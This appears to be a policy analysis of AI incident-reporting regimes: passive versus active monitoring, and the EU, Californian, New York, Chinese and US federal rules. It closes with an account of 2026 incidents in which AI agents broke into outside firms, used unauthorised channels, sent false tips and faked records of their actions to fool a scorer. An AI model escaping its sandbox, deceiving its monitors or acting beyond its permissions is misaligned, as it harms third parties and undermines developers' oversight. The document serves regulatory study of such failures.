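# Passive surveillance, active monitoring and mandated reporting: trade-offs for AI regulators

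## Two separate choices: who looks for the data, and who must report

Adverse event reporting means centrally collecting reports of harm or malfunction once a product is in use. In transport and cybersecurity, it is usually called incident reporting. Governments run such schemes for medicines, vaccines, medical devices, cars and aircraft, and lawmakers have started to write them into the rules for artificial intelligence.

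Agencies want the reports because testing before release misses some problems. A rare side effect may appear only after millions of people have taken a drug, and people use general-purpose AI models in ways that nobody at the company thought to test. Officials and the public also cannot see most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, because private companies hold it, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

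A government that wants this information can wait for reports or look for problems itself. It can also require people to report or only invite them to. Most mandated reporting is passive, because the government still waits for the reports to arrive, so the shorthand "passive versus mandated" confuses two separate choices.

"Passive" and "active" describe who starts the data collection. In passive surveillance, an agency receives reports that others choose or are required to send. In active monitoring, the agency seeks out the data by querying records, sampling, testing or inspecting. "Mandated" and "voluntary" describe whether the law requires a person or organisation to report certain events. A voluntary reporter, such as a user, clinician, researcher or employee, can choose whether to report.

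A company that makes heart pacemakers is a mandated reporter because US law requires it to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, when one of its devices may have contributed to a death. The FDA waits for the report, and until it arrives, the agency's staff may know nothing about the death. *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA's guide to its collection of device reports, calls this a "passive surveillance system".

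A legal duty to report changes what a company does with events it already knows about. It has much less effect on events the company never noticed, and the company still makes the first judgement on whether an event must be reported. An agency that looks for events itself can find some of those the company missed, provided it knows where to look and can get the data.

### "Passive" and "proactive" in the AI proposals

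*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by four Stanford researchers (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest definition of adverse event reporting systems for AI. It defines them as "passive monitoring or surveillance schemes" that government bodies run, alone or with partners, to collect specified information from "mandated or voluntary reporters". Under this definition the systems are always passive, but their designers can choose whether to make reporting a legal duty.

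They then list what a designer has to decide: which events count, what information a report contains and how it is sent, who must or may report, by when, who can see the results, and what penalties or protections apply. In every item, they assume that somebody outside the agency sends the report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and sorts the design choices into seven dimensions. One dimension covers who submits and receives reports, and another covers whether the law requires reporting. So a government can decide that it wants reports from hospitals without yet deciding to require them. Active monitoring has no dimension of its own, and audits appear only as something the recipient of a report may do afterwards.

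*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the vocabulary inconsistently. Governor Gavin Newsom requested this study of how the state should govern the most capable AI models. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define adverse event reporting much as the Stanford paper does, including both mandated and voluntary reporters, but call the system "proactive". A few pages later, they argue that it would be cheap for government to run because of its "passive nature", meaning that the agency relies on others to submit reports and does not have to monitor continuously.

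The two works probably agree. Gailmard, Spence and Daniel Ho, three of the four Stanford authors, also contributed to the California study, and the Stanford paper itself describes federal agencies using reports to "proactively detect" risks. "Proactive" seems to refer to timing. An agency sets up the system before it knows which harms will appear, hoping to learn of them before a lawsuit or a catastrophe reveals them. "Passive" refers to who acts first when something goes wrong, which in both works is the reporter.

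Still, the word "proactive" could mislead a legislator who reads no further, because the agency won't look for the data itself, and the low cost depends on its not doing so. Gailmard and colleagues themselves warn that active monitoring needs money up front for staff, technology and infrastructure, and that a government short of cash may put off that spending.

### Four combinations

Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of oversight, and US health regulators use all of them.

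| | **No legal duty to supply the data** | **Legal duty to supply the data** |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive surveillance: the agency receives reports** | Reports from patients and families to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) | Manufacturers' reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA's device database |
| **Active monitoring: the agency seeks the data** | Queries of health records that willing partners share, as in the Vaccine Safety Datalink | Inspection of a device factory and its files, which the company may not refuse |

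"Voluntary" means something different in each row. A parent who writes to VAERS decides to report a particular event, and most parents in the same position may not bother. A medical organisation that joins the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs, decides once to open its records, and after that nobody has to remember to report anything. Gailmard and colleagues list the Datalink in their table of adverse event reporting systems and mark it "voluntary". That label describes the partners fairly, but the Datalink's inclusion fits poorly with a definition that begins with the word "passive".

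*The OECD AI Incidents Monitor*, a tool from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, actively looks for AI incidents without requiring companies to report them. It scans 150,000 news sources around the world, but it can find only what journalists have already published. Active monitoring therefore does not necessarily reveal more than a good passive system that waits for reports to arrive.

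The labels apply to reporters and data flows more than to whole schemes, and one scheme can have both mandatory and voluntary reporters. FDA's medical device database is a clear example, receiving several hundred thousand reports a year according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes must report under a federal regulation, which FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out. Doctors, patients and consumers report voluntarily. The database holds both sets of reports, but one field in the records gives the type of reporter, and the number on a voluntary report begins with "MW".

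VAERS also mixes voluntary and mandatory reporting, although people often describe it as voluntary. Anyone may send it a report, but the law requires healthcare providers and vaccine manufacturers to report certain events, as CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains. According to the VAERS website, manufacturers must report every adverse event that comes to their attention.

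A system's name is a poor guide to whether the regulator looks for data or waits for reports. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform to replace seven databases, including the one for devices, and named it the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Its reports still come from outside the agency. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, confirms that the launch did not change the FDA's requirements for submitting them.

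Governments can also encourage reporting without requiring it. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a plan that the US Department of Health and Human Services announced in October 2026, which includes payments to doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries. These doctors would still be reporting voluntarily, and VAERS would remain a passive system.

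The term "mandated reporter" can mislead because in child-protection law it means an individual professional, typically a teacher, nurse or social worker, who must tell the authorities about suspected abuse. That person usually reports on somebody else. A company with a duty to report product failures reports on itself, to an agency that may order a recall, and its lawyers will read the definition of a reportable event closely. Lessons about training teachers to spot abuse may carry over to doctors who report on vaccines, but they carry over less well to manufacturers or AI developers.

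### Where the duty to report came from

In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety testing, killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress responded by passing the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before they could market a drug. According to Gailmard and colleagues, drug companies did not have to report adverse reactions after sale until the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962.

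Until 1990, the CDC took reports about vaccines bought with public money and the FDA took reports about vaccines bought privately. The agencies used different forms and requirements, so analysts struggled to combine the reports. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 introduced a duty to report, and the two agencies jointly opened VAERS in 1990.

Congress extended the idea to vehicles in 1974, when it required manufacturers to report safety defects, and in 2000 it added "early warning" reports on defects, injuries and deaths. Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers must report incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while pilots and others can send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to a separate system. The space agency NASA runs that system on the FAA's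 behalf, so the agency that collects the reports cannot suspend a pilot's licence.

In cybersecurity, voluntary cooperation came before legal duties to report. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the Pentagon's research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to software flaws, and companies worked with it by choice. By 2022 all fifty states had laws that made businesses tell people when a breach exposed their personal data. That year Congress also passed a law under which operators of critical infrastructure are to report significant incidents to the federal cyber agency within 72 hours of learning of them.

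### The path of a report

Whatever the industry, a report has to pass through the same steps before it does anyone any good. A faulty infusion pump in a hospital shows them:

1. **Event.** The pump gives a patient too much of a drug.
2. **Notice.** A nurse sees that the patient is getting worse.
3. **Recognition.** Someone suspects the pump and not the illness, and judges that the case meets the reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before the duty to report applies.
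4. **Filing.** The hospital writes the report and sends it.
5. **Receipt.** The agency logs it.
6. **Analysis.** Staff compare it with other reports and look for a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible hazard and calls for investigation.
7. **Action.** The agency warns users, presses for a recall or changes a rule.

A report may pass through another organization before it reaches the regulator. Under the US device rules, a hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but it reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, which then has its own duty to tell the FDA. The device database has fields for several dates, including when the event happened, when hospital staff or the importer became aware of the device's possible role, when the manufacturer learned of it, and when the FDA received the first report. An analyst can use these dates to see how long each step took,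 but the database can't show cases that were never filed.

Those losses multiply. Completeness, the share of reportable events that reach the agency, works out as

completeness = share noticed × share of those recognised × share of those filed × share of those received.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of cases get through each of the four steps. Completeness is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. If a new law makes every reporter file every event it recognises, completeness rises only to about 51 per cent, because the law fixes just one of the four steps. A mandate can do more if it also obliges companies to look for events. Active monitoring can skip the reporter's steps, at least for harms that leave a trace in data the agency can access.

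The last two steps need people. The physician Jake Scott gives an example in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* (2026), an opinion piece for CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 cases of infants who developed a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine. All 15 came from VAERS, a passive surveillance system. The CDC recommended postponing further doses and investigated. To find out whether the risk was real, researchers had to gather their own data and compare vaccinated with unvaccinated infants. They confirmed the risk, and the vaccine left the market.

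Public health has long-standing criteria for judging such systems. In *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, German, Lee and colleagues (2001) count a system as surveillance only if it collects, analyses and shares data for public health action. They list nine attributes to assess, including sensitivity, acceptability, data quality and timeliness, and also ask evaluators to describe the resources a system uses.

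Four measures cover most of what an AI regulator has to weigh. Completeness is close to what the guidelines call sensitivity. Reporter incentives are people's reasons to report, stay quiet or report too much, and they underlie acceptability. Data quality is whether a report is accurate and detailed enough to act on. Both reporters and the agency bear the cost. German and colleagues caution that improving one attribute can damage another, so a system that catches more events may become slower or more complicated to run.

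## What AI companies must report by law, and to whom

What an agency learns from mandated reporters depends first on which events legislators make reportable, and most legislators have not yet decided this for AI. Wei and Heim found that, in July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI. California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

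All these laws combine passive surveillance with mandated reporters. In 2026, governments worried about AI agents escaping test environments and breaking into other people's computers. For those events, the threshold for reporting matters more than the deadline.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act: high-risk systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, or for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

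The provider, which is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must report the incident to the market surveillance authority in the member state where it happened. This authority is the national body that enforces product rules. If the same company or group built both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, the provider usually reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

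Providers must report "serious incidents". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the Act's definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, ties the deadline to the harm:

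- **Two days** for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for any other serious incident.

These deadlines are maximums, counted from the day the provider (or in some cases the system's user) becomes aware of the incident. A provider that has established a likely causal link between the system and the incident must report immediately. Providers may send an incomplete report and finish it later. They must also investigate the incident, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authorities have seven days to act on the report and must notify the Commission immediately.

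Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices and companies already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules must report only breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI-controlled infusion pump kills a patient, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law, so a count of AI deaths based only on Article 73 reports would leave it out.

Article 73 does not require authorities to publish the reports. The Act's own list of provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover omits Article 73, so national governments set most of the penalties for failing to report. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, now allows the AI Office to impose fines on that scale for a breach of any applicable provision involving systems under its authority.

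The Act calls organisations that use a high-risk system deployers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that a deployer takes over the provider's duty to report if it cannot reach the provider within 24 hours. Anyone else can complain to an authority that a company has broken the Act, and the AI Office may investigate in response. This route suits a rejected job applicant better than a user who has only seen a system behave strangely.

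The AI Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on the reporting duty in Article 73. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) appeared that September. It describes the duty as an early warning system that should let authorities identify harmful patterns.

### When Article 73 applies

The original EU AI Act set a general start date of 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products and the duties that go with it. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

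The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, which contains the incident-reporting duty, is in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading the duty has applied to all high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. *Article 73*, on the unofficial edition of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives that date. So does *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the legislative tracker Digital Policy Alert, which describes the Omnibus as bringing the duty forward by a year for AI in regulated products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, instead treats incident reporting as part of the high-risk regime, whose rules it dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

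The law firm's reading looks closer to what will happen in practice. The rules that define a high-risk system are themselves among the postponed sections, so it is hard to say which companies Article 73 could bind today. There is also Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in its amended form. Systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2026 is therefore outside the Act for now, and it may stay outside after December 2027 if the provider leaves the design alone. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

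The reporting duty currently takes effect, formally, on 2 August 2026, but an authority would struggle to defend a fine against a provider for failing to report before December 2027.

### Article 55: the most powerful models

The second EU duty covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not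 an admission of wrongdoing.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines where the law says only "without undue delay". Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories promise a first report within two, ten or fifteen days, on much the same scale as Article 73. The Code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. Signatories also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

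The five-day category matters because the Act's four kinds of harm don't mention cybersecurity. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. They think the Act arguably did not cover the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that future incidents may not be covered. In covering another OpenAI incident, for which the company filed no formal report, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also found the law unclear on how severe an incident must be to require one.

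The AI Office has begun to add active monitoring to a passive scheme. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

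### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, applies to frontier developers. The statute defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
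2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The statute limits "catastrophic risk" to risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

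The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police, so the most urgent warnings need not go to the Office of Emergency Services first.

The office must also run a reporting channel that the public can use. It must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Employees whose job is to manage these risks get legal protection if they report a catastrophic danger.

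The public will see little of these reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year for the legislature and the governor. The first summary may contain little, since Fischer and Presta judge that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident.

Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. Even for a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 per cent.

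*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law's incident reporting falls short of that aim so far, and the study lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both give developers 72 hours to report, a fifth of California's normal limit, and use essentially California's definition.

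New York might have had a wider reporting rule than California's. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill did not always require that harm to have happened, though its definition seems stricter than California's. A company would also have had to report the escape of a model's weights, or a model acting without any request from a user, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Some of the 2026 breakouts would have fit that wording much more easily. Sidhu and colleagues record that the final version adopts California's term and definition instead.

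When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreed version in December 2025, her office said a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The governor's office also said the maximum penalties would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### China

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Providers must also report users who use the service for illegal activity. These duties apply even if nobody has been injured. Illegal content in China includes much political speech, so the authorities may learn more from these reports about what people say and ask than about models that escape their developers' control.

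The Measures set no deadline in days for these reports. They refer mainly to China's existing cybersecurity and data laws for penalties. Users may also report a service directly to the authorities.

### The US federal position

As of 30 November 2026, according to Fischer and Presta, no federal statute clearly required a US developer to report that its AI had broken out of its controls. Narrower duties apply to particular companies or harms. Makers of automated vehicles must report certain crashes. Merken and Scarcella cite a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that gives public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known dangers from its customers. Alarming behaviour that a developer finds in testing may fall under none of these if there is no data breach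 and no customer or investor is injured.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House responded in October 2026 after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during testing. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair any damage promptly. At its first formal meeting some days later, the task force gave Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, the job of working out how companies should report breaches, hacks and similar events to federal officials. Such a demand may influence companies that want the government's goodwill, but they have no clear statutory duty to comply.

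A day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train and evaluate advanced AI agents. The practices introduce the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

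The agencies exclude events caused mainly by an adversary directing the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. They separately define a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share both kinds with the three agencies. According to Hoefer, the agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

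Bills before Congress include one that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate equivalent federal rules or guidance, and a developer that follows them would then satisfy the state's reporting duty.

### Why most of the laws wait for harm

| Scheme | Reportable event | Must harm have happened? | Deadline | Applies from |
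|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably December 2027 and August 2028 in practice |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Yes in the Act; under the Code a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 2 August 2025 |
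| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes for three kinds, no for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE; Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures | Illegal content or illegal use | No | None in days | August 2023 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident or near miss | No | No legal deadline | October 2026, voluntary |

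Legislators have practical reasons to require reports only after harm has occurred. A death or a power cut has a date and usually leaves a record outside the company, so a regulator can prove that the company should have reported it. A near miss may be recorded only in the developer's logs, and people can disagree about what would have happened next. Sidhu and colleagues include how to distinguish an incident from a near miss among the field's open problems. They also ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. Volume is another worry, because developers' automated filters already produce more alerts than staff can easily check. The EU also had an existing model in its product safety system, which mostly deals with goods already on sale.

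An agency that waits for harm learns about some hazards too late. Under the first of California's four kinds of reportable incident, if thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in the state, the developer would not have to report the theft to the Office of Emergency Services until somebody was hurt.

California's one exception is the deception clause. It may require a developer to report a model that deceives it even if nobody has been harmed, because the deception itself may be a warning. However, an event must meet all of the clause's conditions. An agent that openly uses a gap in its test environment has not deceived anyone. The clause also does not clearly cover a model that deceives a customer or an outside testing laboratory, since the target must be the developer. Finally, the episode must have "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe, and someone who works for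 the developer makes that judgment first.

The deadlines generally start when the company becomes aware of the event, so a company that is slow to notice can still report on time. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. EU law does more than California's to make companies look for incidents. Article 55 requires them to "keep track of" incidents, and Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems after sale, though its dates are subject to the same doubts as Article 73's.

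### Training and internal use

Several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were training or testing their models, and the laws differ most in what they cover at those stages. In a hypothetical case, an agent escapes a security test and copies files from another firm's server. Nobody is hurt, and that firm loses nothing it can't replace.

In the EU, the duty to report depends first on whether the model was already on the market. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before that point, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Testing "in real-world conditions" is an exception, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended role. If the agent ran on an unreleased model, the developer has a good argument that it owes no report, and a model that a company keeps for its own researchers may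 never reach the market. If the model was on sale, the duty depends on whether a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident. A signatory of the Code would have five days to report a serious breach.

California's law applies earlier in a model's development. A company can become a frontier developer when it starts a training run, and the state's reporting form has to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. But the copied files injured nobody, so the developer would have to report only if its agent had deceived it in a way that met every condition of the fourth clause. The New York and Illinois laws will probably lead to the same result, but with shorter reporting deadlines.

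China's Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The three US agencies' practices cover the case most clearly, provided the agent's actions were significant and nobody had told it to take them. Those practices are voluntary.

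## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

During 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies, entered a government statistics portal and sent false information to public bodies. Few of these incidents clearly met a legal threshold for reporting, but governments and the public still learned of them, sometimes months later. The delays give a rough measure of how well each channel of disclosure worked.

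| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When a government learned | When the public learned | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | About 10–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | EU, by about 21 July | The break-in on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | California: no. EU: disputed |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Earlier in 2026 | Anthropic | EU, before 30 July | 30 July | EU: disputed |
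| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | EU, date undisclosed | Early September | EU: unclear |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, around August | September | September | No clear duty |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September | No clear duty |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | 9 October | No clear duty |
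| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July | Anthropic, late September | Unclear | By 9 October | No clear duty |
| Anthropic model attacks a software project during a UK government test | July | The government testers | A government body ran the test | By 18 September | No clear duty |
| OpenAI's own list of 19 cases, which may overlap with those above | Mostly May and June | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 October | Unclear |

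### Hugging Face: the victim spoke first

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, by harmoniousdiscourse, the company's security team had caught the intruder but did not know which model was behind it. The public learned five days later that the agents were OpenAI's.

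OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for help with an internal cybersecurity test they were taking. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, staff connected it to the Hugging Face break-in, and by 21 July the company had told Hugging Face and the public. Hugging Face's announcement probably helped, because it gave OpenAI's investigators a known break-in to compare with their own logs.

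OpenAI had missed earlier chances to recognise the problem. In late May one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that outage did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI, or see why it mattered, so nobody with the authority to stop the tests had recognised the problem.

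A duty to report near misses might have brought the May sightings to a regulator about six weeks before the attack. It would have worked only if the team that made the sightings had understood them, or if the rule had been simple enough to follow without understanding them, such as a requirement to report any unauthorised internet access.

The May sightings also complicate any deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an event. One team at a large developer can know something that the people responsible for reporting do not. OpenAI learned of the break-in in July, but a regulator could argue that the company had known of the underlying loss of control since May.

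### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They estimated that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at around $400,000.

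OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, the second time because the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data. It then gave them a fuller set of transcripts. An agency that receives a written report and cannot ask for more would not have been able to fill those gaps.

METR's investigation had considerable limits, however. OpenAI chose the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's handling of the affair. METR therefore did not investigate why the May sightings led nowhere, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the company's own investigation, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report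 before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It stands by its findings, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a government inspector with a right of entry would not need an invitation and so would not have the same worry.

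### California's threshold

California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar view in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was injured, so only California's clause on models that deceive their developers could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the clause's last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. They could not say much about deception because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

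METR's investigation later found evidence that agents had tried to deceive. They researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale faking in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. Lawyers could argue about whether fooling a scorer amounts to subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring", and the condition about catastrophic risk would still have to be met.

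METR published this 37 days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in. California's normal deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days. OpenAI's staff may have known sooner, since they held the transcripts, but a developer will often have to decide whether an incident is reportable before anyone has finished the work needed to tell. Arnold and Llerena object to the statute on this ground, arguing that a reporting law exists to produce such information and should not require a company to have it before filing.

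### What the EU AI Office did

According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a European Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public. If that is right, OpenAI contacted the Commission within about a day of making the connection. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its power to fine them began on 2 August.

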